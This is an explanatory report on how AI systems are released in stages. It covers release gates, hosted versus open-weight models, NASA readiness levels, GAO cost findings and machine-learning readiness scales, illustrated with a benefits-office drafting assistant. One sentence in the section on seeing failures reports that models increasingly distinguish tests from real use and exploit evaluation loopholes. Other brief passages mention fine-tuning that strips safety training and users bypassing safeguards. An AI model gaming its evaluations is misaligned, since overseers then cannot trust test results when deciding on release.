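# Release gates and iterative fielding for AI systems

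## What it means to release an AI system in stages

An AI developer that releases a system in stages makes it available to one group after another, perhaps starting with its own staff, then a few outside testers, then customers, then anyone who wants it. After each stage, someone decides whether to continue. Most developers follow some version of this process. They differ in how much they insist on knowing before the first outsider uses the system, and in how much they are willing to find out afterwards. Spacecraft engineers and the builders of large software systems faced the same choice decades earlier and chose differently from each other.

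### What a developer releases

Releasing an AI system can mean handing over different things. The core of a modern AI system is a trained model, which contains a very large set of numbers called weights. According to NTIA, the US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, training sets the values of these weights, which then determine the model's output for a given input.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. The filter is separate from the model's weights, so the developer can tighten it without retraining the model, and a person who obtains only the weights does not get the filter.

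Outsiders may use the finished product through a website or an app. They may send requests to the model from their own software through an application programming interface (API), which is how one company's customer-service chatbot can run on another company's model. Or they may download the weights and run the model on their own machines, which makes it an open-weight model. Before outsiders have any access, the developer's own staff may have used the model for practical work. This is called internal deployment, and failures during it have real consequences.

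### Hosted models and published weights

When a developer offers a model through a product or an API, the weights stay on servers it controls, and every request passes through those servers. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, close an account, change a filter, or withdraw a version and restore an earlier one (a rollback). It loses these controls when it publishes the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that much of existing risk management takes these controls for granted.

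Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot reliably withdraw them, because people make copies. Removing the weights from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, leaves those copies in place. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which distributed its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party able to stop the sharing. Takedown requests may work somewhat better for very large or heavily used models, since these tend to run in commercial data centres, but they are not a sound basis for planning a release.

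Open-weight models are also harder to fix after release. A fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once, but a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it, and a malicious user will not. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. One skilled team can do this and share the result, so that people with no skill can download a version without safeguards.

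Publishing weights still has benefits. Outside researchers can inspect the model and check the developer's claims. Hospitals, banks and public offices can run it without sending confidential records to anyone else.

A hosted release is not completely reversible either. A rollback stops future use but does not undo past harm. Other developers may also have already copied some of the model's capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can spread capabilities even from models whose weights are secret. Still, published weights cannot be recalled at all, so a cautious developer offers hosted access before releasing any weights. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in this order. According to Tse and colleagues, whose account is partly the developer's own, vetted security partners first examined the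 model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered broader access and an API, and it released the weights last, once safety evaluations were complete.

### An assistant in a benefits office

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from an example. Suppose a public benefits office wants an AI assistant to draft replies to claimants' letters. A clerk would read each draft, correct it and send it.

Before any clerk uses the assistant, the office and its supplier test it on 500 old letters whose correct answers they know. They also ask a few people to try to trick it into revealing one claimant's details to another. Testing a system before real users depend on it is called pre-release evaluation. For general-purpose models, it includes standard sets of problems (benchmarks), deliberate attacks on the model's safeguards (red-teaming), and tests of whether the model could help someone do serious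 damage. Developers usually test many times and go back to training when the results are disappointing.

Good marks on the old letters are some evidence of the assistant's *maturity*, which is how far it has been shown to work under the conditions in which the office will use it. The evidence may be weaker than the office hopes, because the old letters were perhaps typed and complete, while this month's post includes bad scans, handwriting and questions about a rule that changed last week. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests often overstates how useful a system will be because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Maturity also depends on the use, so an assistant that is mature for housing queries may be immature for disability appeals.

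The office now needs a *release gate*, a decision point that a system passes only if stated evidence meets stated criteria and a named body agrees. Here the gate might require that no more than five of the 500 drafts misstate an amount or a deadline, that no attack extracts personal data, and that the head of service and the data protection officer both sign. A test score can't settle whether to release the system unless there is a criterion to judge it against. Criteria are little help if nobody has the authority to enforce them, particularly when the supplier has already announced a launch date.

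Once the assistant passes the gate, twelve clerks begin using it on live correspondence. Giving a system to its users for real work is called *fielding*. If the office then improves the assistant based on the clerks' reports, fields the new version and repeats the process, it is practising *iterative fielding*.

How much the office learns depends on *exposure*, the number of uses, users or hours in which the system could fail. Suppose a fault occurs in one draft out of every 5,000. The test on 500 letters will most likely miss it. Twelve clerks who each handle 40 drafts a day get through 9,600 in twenty working days, and should meet the fault about twice. If the ministry extends the assistant to 3,000 clerks, they will produce 120,000 drafts a day, and the fault will occur about 24 times a day. More exposure makes a fault easier to find but also multiplies the harm it does, and much of the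 difficulty of staged release lies in finding faults before they do too much harm.

### Prove first, or release and learn

One approach to the office's problem is for the developer to test the system under increasingly realistic conditions and keep it from ordinary users until the evidence is good. The other is to field an early version, accept that it is imperfect, and use experience with it to decide what to build next.

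The best-known tool of the first approach comes from NASA. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, agency researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-step scale in 1974. NASA did not formally define the steps until 1989, and it moved to nine in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a NASA white paper, describes the scale as a measure of maturity that runs from basic principles to proven operation and lets managers compare very different technologies. The scale appeals to an agency that cannot easily repair a spacecraft after launch, but moving up it takes time. NASA's example of a quick ascent is the chevron, a saw-toothed edge that makes jet engines quieter, which took about seven years to get from concept to commercial aircraft.

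The classic statement of the second approach in software is Barry Boehm's *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, published in 1986 and for a wider readership in 1988. Boehm objected to making projects complete elaborate specifications before anyone had seen the program work. Users of interactive software often cannot say what they want until they see it, so teams were specifying what they did not understand and then writing large amounts of unusable code. Boehm proposed building in cycles and choosing the work for each cycle based on the remaining risks. Washington Technology's *What is spiral development?* (2003) describes how the US Department of Defense later adapted the idea to get newer technology into vehicles and computer systems faster.

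A project can field its system repeatedly and still put a gate between one version and the next. Boehm ended every cycle with a review at which the people responsible had to commit themselves to the next one, and he thought full specification in advance was the most effective method for some software, such as secure operating systems. A later restatement, *Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000), added fixed milestones to the cycles and described a firm, C-Bridge, that used their equivalent as gates between phases while delivering online shops and similar applications in 12 to 24 weeks. Gated development can also include changes after release, as Mankins counted the last small repairs after launch as part of reaching the top of NASA's scale.

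AI developers also combine release gates with iterative fielding, in varying proportions. OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses. It has since adopted "iterative deployment", its term for iterative fielding done to learn about safety. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI improves through a continuous series of systems, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from experience with the current one. In the same document, OpenAI commits to evaluations before deployment and to clear criteria for deployment, and concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The argument depends heavily on continuity, because a developer can learn little from the use of earlier models about a capability that none of them had.

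### Working, safe and dangerous

Discussions of whether a system is ready often go wrong because people don't notice that they mean different things by "ready". One person is asking whether the system works, another whether it is safe, and a third how dangerous it could be if it works.

A mature system, meaning one that works well, can still be unsafe, because safety depends on the harm it is likely to do in its actual setting, with its filters, its users and the people who check its output. For example, the benefits assistant's drafts could be so good that the clerks stop reading them. The rare wrong deadline, which a clerk would have caught in the first week, would then go out in the post, and the office would be less safe even though the assistant had not changed.

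Dangerous capability is a separate concern. It means what somebody could do with the underlying model if the safeguards were absent. Tse and colleagues use the term "enabling capability" for the abilities that make a harmful scenario possible. The model that drafts letters about housing benefit may also be able to write code for breaking into the payments database. Having it draft more letters, in testing or in use, would not reveal that ability, so somebody has to test for it deliberately.

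Evidence of maturity is a reason to release a system more widely, while evidence of dangerous capability is a reason to add safeguards or hold back. A more competent model will often provide both, so AI developers set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards however mature the system is. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards. The models worked, but pre-release testing could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

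A developer can argue that a hosted model's safeguards keep a dangerous ability out of reach, though users do sometimes get around them. That argument is much weaker for published weights, and Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by the worst version a well-resourced actor could make from it, and set lower thresholds for it than for a hosted model. On the other side, NTIA holds that what matters for policy is marginal risk, meaning the risk that publication adds to what people can already do with closed models and other technologies. That seems right for a single decision, but it can mislead over a series of releases, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next and small additions accumulate.

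### Seeing failures in time

A developer that tries to prove a system safe before release needs its tests to reveal failures, while one that releases and learns needs failures to appear in use and reach someone who can fix them before serious harm is done. Developers can't safely assume either. Bengio and colleagues find that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. NTIA warns that the evidence that would justify restricting a model's weights might arise only after release, and a restriction can do little if the weights are already public.

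The benefits office has the same problem on a smaller scale. A claimant who receives a wrong deadline may miss an appeal, lose the money and blame herself. She does not complain, so the clerk never learns of the error, and the office records her letter as answered on time. This is a hidden failure, because neither pre-release tests nor months of use have revealed it. Given the evidence they have, the managers would be right to extend the assistant to the whole country.

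## Technology readiness levels and how a level becomes a gate

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a technology's score on NASA's nine-step maturity scale. A level becomes a gate when an organisation requires a project to reach it before continuing. The US Department of Defense has required TRLs in new procurement programmes since 2001, according to *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015), which drew on interviews with staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was comparing readiness levels with project outcomes before then.

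### The nine levels

The scale usually rates a component, such as a valve or sensor, that uses new materials or works on a new principle. The table condenses NASA's definitions. A "breadboard" is a rough assembly of parts on a bench.

| Level | What engineers have done | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | None specified |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or an application | None specified |
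| 3 | Proved the critical function by analysis and experiment | None specified |
| 4 | Validated a component or breadboard | Laboratory |
| 5 | Validated a component or breadboard | Relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype of the system or a subsystem | Relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system | Operational environment (for NASA, space) |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it by testing | Ground or flight |
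| 9 | Operated the actual system successfully | Real missions |

As the levels rise, the thing being tested grows from a part to a finished system, and the test conditions get closer to real use. The hardware may stay the same from level 4 to level 5, but testing moves out of the laboratory. Level 6 keeps the conditions of level 5 but requires testing a prototype of the system or of a large piece of it. At level 7, the prototype has to work where the finished system will be used.

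A level records the most demanding kind of test a technology has passed, but not its failure rate. Level 9 requires successful operation, but the definition doesn't specify how many missions or hours, so a system that has succeeded once and one that has succeeded a thousand times can both be at level 9.

### From test results to a score

GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) divides an assessment into five steps. First, the organisation plans the assessment and picks a team. The team then identifies the critical technologies, assesses them and writes a report, and managers use the findings. The benefits office could follow the same steps for its letter-drafting assistant.

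The Department of Defense calls a technology critical if the system depends on it to meet an operational requirement and if the technology, or its use in the system, is new or poses a major technical risk. The program that reads handwritten letters and the model that drafts replies would both qualify, but the assistant's login page would not. Some oil and gas companies score everything instead, and a consultant told Olechowski and colleagues about spreadsheets that list every nut and bolt. A short list saves work but may omit the part that later fails. It also goes out of date, so Raytheon's teams look for new critical technologies when a system's architecture changes.

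Some programmes skip this step. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that, since 2018, 11 programmes had joined the Pentagon's fast track for weapons without identifying any critical technologies. The track, formally called the middle tier of acquisition, gives a programme five years to produce a prototype or field a system. The Army's XM30 infantry vehicle identified its critical technologies seven years after joining, and several of them were immature.

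The team next must decide what counts as a relevant environment, meaning test conditions that reproduce the features of real use that affect performance. These might be vacuum, radiation and launch vibration for a spacecraft part, and would be this month's post, including bad scans, for the handwriting program. GAO normally counts a technology as mature at level 7, but it accepts level 6 for satellites because few developers can test a prototype in space.

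A score also applies to only one configuration in one environment. NASA's handbook gives level 9 only to a unit that has already operated in an identical configuration and environment, and the same unit in a different configuration drops to level 5. The benefits office's claims database may have run for ten years, but it has never handled requests from an AI assistant, so under NASA's rule it would lose its level 9 when the supplier connected the two. A NASA staff member told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency was still considering whether replacing a single part of a proven vehicle lowers the whole vehicle's score, although the handbook implies that it does.

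Then the team collects the test results. The definitions contain the terms "validation" and "demonstration" but set no pass mark and don't specify whether to test under ordinary or worst-case conditions. A risk manager at Bombardier, the aircraft maker, described reviews in which one engineer asked for a particular test and another thought a simulation would be enough. A team can avoid much of this disagreement by writing down the tests and pass marks before anyone has seen a result.

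Independent assessors then score each technology, and the system takes the score of its lowest-scoring part. *A Sociotechnical Readiness Level Framework for the Development of Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2024) describes this rule as standard. If the drafting model is at level 6 but the handwriting program is at level 4, because it has only read clean samples in the supplier's laboratory, the assistant is at level 4. A Raytheon director defended the rule to Olechowski and colleagues by saying that it quickly shows a manager where to put resources.

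### From a score to a decision

The Department of Defense expects technologies to reach level 4 by milestone A, when technology development starts; level 6 by milestone B, when the department commits to developing the system; and level 7 by milestone C, when production starts. GAO wants technologies to reach level 7 by milestone B, which means demonstrating them in a realistic environment, whereas the department accepts a relevant one at that gate.

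Milestone B is the decision on whether to start building a product that soldiers might not use for years, so it is not a release gate. The maturity test comes this early because engineers design the rest of the system around each critical technology. If that technology turns out heavier, hotter or slower than they assumed, they have to redesign the components around it too. A release gate comes at the end of development and protects users, but it needs the same elements as Milestone B.

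Robert Cooper, a scholar of product development, described those parts in his stage-gate model, which many manufacturers use for new products. The model divides a project into stages with a gate before each one. The project team brings agreed deliverables to the gate, and senior managers who control the money judge them against criteria everyone knew beforehand. The managers can choose "go" to start the next stage, "kill" to end the project, "hold" to suspend it, perhaps because another project has a better claim on the staff, or "recycle" to have the team redo the work.

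Suppose the benefits office's gate requires level 6 and the assistant is at level 4 because of the handwriting program. The managers can recycle the project and have the supplier test the program on real post. They can hold until a better program comes on the market, or kill the project. They might also change the product so that the immature part is no longer critical, by having clerks type out handwritten letters and giving the assistant only the rest. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) found that when a technology lagged behind what the product needed, managers of successful projects could take more time or reduce the requirements until an older, mature technology would do. A team that has developed a back-up technology can also switch to it, but a NASA manager told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency treats back-ups as good practice and does not require them.

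Managers can also let a project through a gate it has failed, which organisations call a waiver or a dispensation. At BP, a waiver needs a written report and 15 signatures, from engineers, the project lead, independent verifiers and vice-presidents. At the Department of Defense, the official in charge of the milestone decides after considering the project manager's plan for reducing the risk. Olechowski and colleagues found no formal procedure at the other organisations they studied, even though projects commonly arrived at a gate below the required level. Exceptions presumably still happen there, and nobody has to record who accepted the risk. BP's procedure does leave a record, but with so many signatories, each may feel that the others are responsible.

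Most programmes can pass a gate without meeting its standard. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), a review of 62 weapon programmes, found that only 16 percent had begun system development with all their critical technologies mature by GAO's standard. The figure was 44 percent at the design review, about halfway through development, and a third of programmes still fell short at the decision to start production. Only 32 percent had met the Department of Defense's lower standard at the start of development, though some of those that fell short predated the requirement. GAO concluded that the department's policy lacked controls to enforce it.

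An extreme example is Future Combat Systems, an Army programme to build a family of networked vehicles, sensors and weapons. According to Nextgov's *GAO Guide Helps Agencies Tell When Emerging Tech is Primetime Ready* (2016), GAO reported in 2008 that 42 of the programme's 44 critical technologies were still immature halfway through its schedule. The readiness scores were available to anyone who asked, but no decision-maker was willing to act on a bad one, and the Army eventually scrapped the programme after spending $12 billion.

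### What an early score predicts

In its 1999 study, GAO applied the scale to 23 technologies from defence and commercial projects and compared the levels with the projects' outcomes. When a technology was successfully incorporated into a product, managers had recognised the gap between its maturity and the product's needs and closed it before product development began. In unsuccessful cases, rigid performance requirements had often forced the product manager to accept an immature technology. GAO also found that successful organisations made a separate science and technology group responsible for maturing a technology, so that the person with a product deadline did not decide whether it was ready. These were case studies, and assessors who already know how a project ended may find it easy to interpret its early score as a warning.

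The figures people usually quote come from the 2007 review. GAO compared programmes that began development with mature technologies to those that did not, and measured how far each group had departed from its first full estimate. The headline figures are averages that give more weight to expensive programmes. A footnote adds unweighted averages for the cost figures.

| Change from first full estimate | Mature at start | Immature at start |
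|---|---|---|
| Development cost, weighted | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Development cost, simple average | 7% | 56% |
| Cost per unit bought, weighted | Under 1% | 30% |
| Cost per unit bought, simple average | 21% | 31% |
| Average delay | Under 1 month | Over 20 months |

The gap in development cost is large with either method. The gap in unit cost shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 10 when every programme counts equally, so a few expensive programmes account for much of the 30-point gap. The mature group was also small, with about ten of the 62 programmes (16 percent).

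GAO also found that development costs grew by 8.4 percent for programmes that met the department's lower standard. That group includes the programmes that met the higher standard, whose costs grew by only 2.6 percent, so costs must have grown by more than 8.4 percent for those that met only the lower standard. The last step, from a relevant environment to a realistic one, seems to go with meaningfully lower cost growth.

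The 2026 review shows the pattern continuing on the fast track. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes joined it with technologies at level 6 or lower, some at level 3 or 4. Of the eight still on the track, seven still had immature technologies. The B-52 bomber's engine replacement, which began on the track, is now expected to take 14 years to deliver an initial capability. The F-15EX fighter joined with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. Shelby Oakley, the GAO director responsible for the review, said in comments published by Army Times that programmes were using the track to mature technologies, which was why the military was not getting new capabilities any faster. GAO has recommended that fast-track programmes start only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The department agreed, but GAO still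 lists the recommendation as open.

Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and GAO blames much of the delay on fixing requirements years before anyone builds anything. One of its examples is OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, which took 13 years and more than $7 billion before an Air Force official recommended cancelling it. GAO had warned in 2019 that the programme was not incorporating user feedback and that unresolved problems were accumulating. It wants programmes to field a "minimum viable product", the smallest set of capabilities that users would find worth having, and to improve it in later versions, adding other technologies as they mature. On this view, a strict maturity gate at the start makes quick iteration possible, because no version has to wait for a technology to mature.

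These comparisons are all correlations, and the two groups might differ for other reasons. A programme that begins with mature technologies is often attempting something easier. The F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, and it would probably have gone more smoothly than a hypersonic missile under any gate. The 2007 figures also measure growth over an estimate, so they reflect bad forecasting as well as bad engineering. A programme with immature technologies could avoid "cost growth" by forecasting a higher cost, which GAO names as one of three choices open to decision-makers. Holding such a programme back until its technologies matured would then have improved the forecast, but might have saved less money than the figures suggest.

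Olechowski and colleagues cite two other studies, with mixed results. In a study of 37 weapon systems, guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns. Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi found no significant correlation between conducting a formal readiness assessment and a programme's performance. The two results are compatible, because starting with mature technology may well help even if an assessment that managers ignore does not.

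GAO's comparisons also cover only cost and schedule. They do not count injuries, accidents or security breaches by starting level, and a weapon delivered on time can still endanger its crew. An AI developer can cite these figures as evidence that building on unproven parts is expensive, but not that a high readiness score prevents harm. The scale also leaves out other things that matter before release. *A Sociotechnical Readiness Level Framework* describes separate scales that other researchers have proposed for regulatory approval, market demand, public acceptance and the readiness of the organisation.

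### Where the scale misleads

The levels are ranks, not quantities. Level 8 is higher than level 4 but not twice as mature, and the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 6 to 7. This makes averages meaningless. Suppose system A has parts at levels 4 and 8, and system B has parts at levels 5 and 6. A's average is 6 and B's is 5.5, so A looks more mature. Relabeling levels 4, 5, 6 and 8 as 10, 40, 50 and 60 keeps them in the same order, but A's average becomes 35 and B's becomes 45, so B looks more mature. The definitions give no reason to prefer either set of labels.

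Scoring a system by its lowest part avoids this problem, since B's lowest part outranks A's however one labels the levels. Managers still want a single figure that accounts for every part. Brian Sauser and colleagues proposed the system readiness level, a value between 0 and 1 calculated from the scores of the parts and of the connections between them. A team at John Deere, the tractor maker, tried it and gave up because the mathematics did not work for them. A NASA technologist told Olechowski and colleagues that everybody would like such a measure but nobody had yet produced a useful one.

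Practitioners worry more about integration. A score describes a part, and parts that work separately may fail together. For *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (2016), Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues showed respondents 15 known problems in sets of five and asked them to pick the most and least critical in each set. The 113 people who completed the exercise ranked integration first, choosing it as most critical 237 times and as least critical 30 times. The maturity of interfaces, the points where parts connect, came second. About three-quarters of all survey respondents belonged to a professional body for systems engineers, whose job is largely integration, so the ranking may partly reflect who answered.

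There are two main proposals for assessing how well parts are integrated. Sauser and colleagues would score each interface from 1 to 9, as the existing scale does for each part. Jimenez and Mavris object to the arithmetic used to combine the part and interface scores. They would instead write integration into the definition of every level, so that a part could not advance unless its integration with neighbouring parts did too. The second proposal seems better suited to a gate, because it yields a test that a team can pass or fail. The existing scale requires a prototype of the system or a subsystem from level 6 upwards, but it includes no guidance on which connections to test.

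A level also doesn't show how hard the next one will be to reach. An engineering manager at BP described new valves for a blowout preventer, the assembly that seals an oil well in an emergency. The valves were at level 3 because nobody had tested them under the sea, and the lowest-part rule put the whole preventer at level 3 too, which alarmed the management. Raising the valves to level 5 would have taken only a few tests in a pressure chamber. Another part at level 5 might need years of research to reach level 6, and a manager who funds only the parts at the lowest level would neglect it. On one project with more than 500 components, BP rated the development difficulty of each as low, medium or high alongside its level. Such ratings help, although Tomaschek and colleagues note that people still estimate the remaining effort by gut instinct.

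Finally, the people who score a technology may want it to score well. An engineering manager at John Deere said that whoever favours a technology will always read its level as higher than everyone else does. The engineer leading the work is often the only person who understands it well enough to judge, but may be competing for funds or reluctant to admit that years of effort have gone badly. Funding bodies add to the pressure when they make a level a condition of a grant, as the European Commission has done. Users disagree about how serious this subjectivity is, and survey respondents picked it as the most critical problem 123 times and as the least critical 106 times.

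Outside assessors reduce the bias but need a fixed standard, and the wording of the scale varies. Alstom, which makes power equipment, had at least three versions in use across its divisions. The National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, whose source is GAO's guide, places level 5 in the laboratory and level 7 in a relevant environment, while NASA's definitions require a relevant environment for level 5 and an operational one for level 7. A supplier could report a 7 in good faith to a customer who would have called the same evidence a 6. A gate that names the tests, conditions and pass marks avoids this problem. Engineers who wanted to apply the scale to machine learning, where a part can change whenever its training data does, had to write their own definitions of this kind.

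## Readiness scales made for machine learning

NASA's scale works best for a part that does not change after engineers test it and that operates in conditions they can specify in advance. A valve roughly fits that description, but a machine learning system, which learns its behaviour from training data, often does not.

### Why the classical scale fits AI badly

A general-purpose model has no single relevant environment. It may draft benefit letters for one customer and write software for another, and different conditions affect its performance in each job. Its developer could claim level 9 because millions of people use it, but the benefits office would learn almost nothing from that about how well the model drafts letters on housing arrears. The office therefore has to score its own assistant.

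Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that even a narrow model can reach level 7, with a prototype in the field, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a target-recognition program might excel in clear weather but fail in fog. A single field demonstration therefore reveals less about a model than about a mechanical system, which typically fails in predictable and repeatable ways.

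Maturity can also fall after release even if no one changes the system. *Data drift* is a change in the inputs, for example when claimants start sending phone photographs instead of scans. *Concept drift* is a change in the right answer to the same input, for example when a new rule shortens the time allowed for an appeal. The decline may be hard to notice. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a recycling app that relies on a sequence of several models and the user's input. A slight decline in the first model may have little effect on the next step until an unusual picture causes the whole app to fail. The classical definitions describe how a system reaches level 9 but not how it loses that level through neglect.

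Retraining causes a different problem because it changes the system but not its name. Software engineers usually limit risk by changing one component at a time. This is often impossible in machine learning, and Lavin and colleagues cite an earlier principle from Sculley and colleagues: "changing anything changes everything". Under NASA's rule, a proven unit returns to level 5 when its configuration changes. A strict reading of the rule would prevent a model retrained every month from ever settling at level 9, while a loose reading would let the new model keep its predecessor's score.

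### Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels

Lavin and colleagues from companies, universities and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed a ten-level scale called Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL). Each level has its own work, data and review. The final version of their paper, *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2022.

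| Level | Work | Data | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Read the literature and work out the mathematics | None required | The head of the research team |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Run small experiments on particular properties of the model | A sample, real or synthetic | Fellow researchers |
| 2. Proof of principle | Test the research claims in simulated conditions | Public benchmarks or simulations | Whether the claims hold and others can reproduce them |
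| 3. System development | Turn research code into a sound prototype | Much as at level 2 | Engineers join the panel |
| 4. Proof of concept | Try the technology on a real application | Real and representative | Usefulness, data quality, privacy and security |
| 5. Capability | Make it a module of a larger process and hand it from research to product staff | As at level 4, for more users | Whether everyone with a stake agrees on the product's requirements |
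| 6. Application development | Write product-quality code | Other sources and deliberately difficult examples | Code quality, ethics and, without exception, legal compliance |
| 7. Integration | Connect it to existing systems | Fixed reference sets and checks for data errors | Data pipelines, test suites and ethics |
| 8. Flight-ready | Show that the final form works under expected conditions | Automatic logging in place | Representatives of all stakeholders, who decide whether to deploy |
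| 9. Deployment | Monitor, maintain and improve | Continuous logs of inputs and outputs | Owners and stakeholders, at regular intervals |

The review panel grows as the consequences of a mistake become more serious. A PhD supervisor can pass a project at level 0, while at level 8 people from every affected group go through each requirement and the evidence for it. At every review, the reviewers work through an ethics checklist and either pass the technology or list what it still lacks. Reviews continue throughout level 9, giving the owners regular chances to notice drift.

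Standards for the code rise too. At level 1, Lavin and colleagues discourage full testing because researchers should be trying ideas quickly. They think most teams go wrong at levels 5 to 7. Companies usually fine-tune a pretrained model on their own data and deploy it, skipping the work of fitting it into a larger system. Netflix offered a $1 million prize for a better recommendation algorithm but never fully deployed the winning solution because doing so would have taken too much engineering work.

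At level 7, the team tests every version of the model on a "golden dataset", a fixed set of cases. It also uses metamorphic testing, which checks relations between answers and is useful when nobody knows the correct answer. For example, the benefits office could change only the claimant's name in a letter and check that the amount in the draft stays the same. At level 8, the team runs the system in shadow mode, in which it processes live inputs but nobody acts on the results.

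MLTRL's level numbers do not match those of the classical nine-level scale. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) equates MLTRL level 4, the first to require real data, with level 5 of the classical scale.

Each technology also has a TRL Card, a running record that names its owners and reviewers and the current versions of code, model and data. The card also includes assumptions and known weaknesses, which developers often don't write down. Lavin and colleagues print an example for a program that helps doctors examine brain tissue. The example is at least partly a mock-up, since it lists S. Wozniak and S. Jobs as the product's owner and reviewer. The program is at level 4 and classifies the five main brain cancer types with over 97 percent accuracy. But the card lists the assumption that images in use come from exactly the same sensor as the training images, so a hospital with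 a different scanner would know that it can't rely on the 97 percent figure.

MLTRL's most useful addition is the *switchback*, which returns a component to an earlier level, where it must pass the reviews again. The team may take a component back to research after discovering a technical gap, or a review panel may send it back, often because money or priorities have changed. Other switchbacks are built into the process, including one from level 9 to level 4 for improvements based on experience in the field. Any change to a deployed version returns it to level 7 or earlier. A retrained model therefore loses its place at level 9, but the team does not have to repeat the original research, which is a reasonable compromise.

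However, a team can't go back to a level it never completed. Most projects start around level 3 or 4 with somebody else's model, and Lavin and colleagues warn that such a team may not be equipped for the research levels below. The benefits office is in this position. If its drafts go wrong because of a problem inside the purchased model, it can change the instructions, the filters or the supplier, but it can't redo the supplier's research.

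### From a meteor camera to a working detector

One project Lavin and colleagues describe is CAMS, a NASA-backed survey that has filmed the night sky with hundreds of ordinary security cameras since 2010. At first, scientists collected hard disks of recordings and decided by hand which streaks of light were meteors. In 2017 the Frontier Development Lab, an AI research programme for NASA and the European Space Agency, set out to automate the work.

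At level 1 the team studied other sources of light that a camera might record at night, including satellites, aircraft and cats' eyes. At levels 2 and 3 it built a rough version of the whole process, from recording to classification, and then improved the model and the surrounding software together. The level 4 panel included astronomers, engineers and product managers as well as machine learning researchers. According to Lavin and colleagues, the panel made the team compare the model with existing methods and deal with imbalance in the data, which the team would probably have overlooked on its own.

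At level 5 the team built a website where anyone could view the previous night's meteors and check the model's classifications. Users' daily comments led to a new training technique at level 6. The team then had to connect the model to older software that partner organisations had written. At level 8 the team tried using ten years of unlabelled recordings, which improved test scores slightly. It sent this feature back to level 7 for further work, so the feature did not delay the rest of the system. After deployment, staff found that the model mistook fireflies in Australia and New Zealand for meteors, and scientists now check the model's low-confidence detections.

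The survey grew six-fold and found ten new meteor showers. Automation evidently helped, but it is harder to tell how much the MLTRL levels contributed, because Lavin and colleagues have no similar project without them for comparison. Missing a meteor does not injure anyone, so the case is better evidence about project management than about safety. It does show that a gated process can include feedback from outside users well before the final gate.

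### Readiness against generality

Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo took another approach in 2020 for AI Watch, the European Commission's monitoring programme for AI. They kept the nine classical levels but charted readiness against generality, meaning the range of tasks the technology should handle. The same technology can therefore have different levels for different ranges of tasks. An assistant that answers typed questions about housing benefit might be at level 8, while one that handles any letter about any benefit might be at level 4. A supplier could present accurate evidence for the narrow assistant while selling the broad one.

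Vasquez and colleagues summarise the charts as showing that only narrow applications reached high readiness. That finding predates the mass use of general-purpose chatbots and may no longer hold. The reason for drawing the charts still applies, because a chatbot can be popular without having been shown to work on each task its users try.

### Minimum scores on five criteria

The AI Readiness Level framework adds conditions that a technical demonstration can leave out. Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, designed it for national security, and Browne and Bailey developed it for combat systems the following year. A system must meet a minimum standard on each of five criteria before it can advance:

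- *Alignment* means that the system stays within its commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement. A drone that looks for targets in a no-strike zone would fail.
- *Justified confidence* means that test results, including tests under stress, give good reason to trust the system.
- *Governance* covers accountability, monitoring, version control and a way to shut the system down.
- *Human readiness* means that operators know when to rely on the system and when to overrule it.
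- *Data readiness* means that the training and test data cover the conditions of use. A drone's vision system that has seen only summer landscapes would score low for winter operations.

The weakest criterion limits the level, so excellent test results can't make up for untrained operators. Vasquez and colleagues report that the framework's designers interviewed defence experts, who considered the classical scale an ineffective measure for AI. Vasquez and colleagues also report that commercially mature systems, at level 9 on the classical scale, scored as low as 1 in the framework's case studies. Browne and colleagues call these systems hypothetical, so the case studies show that the two scales can differ this much, but not how often they do for products on the market.

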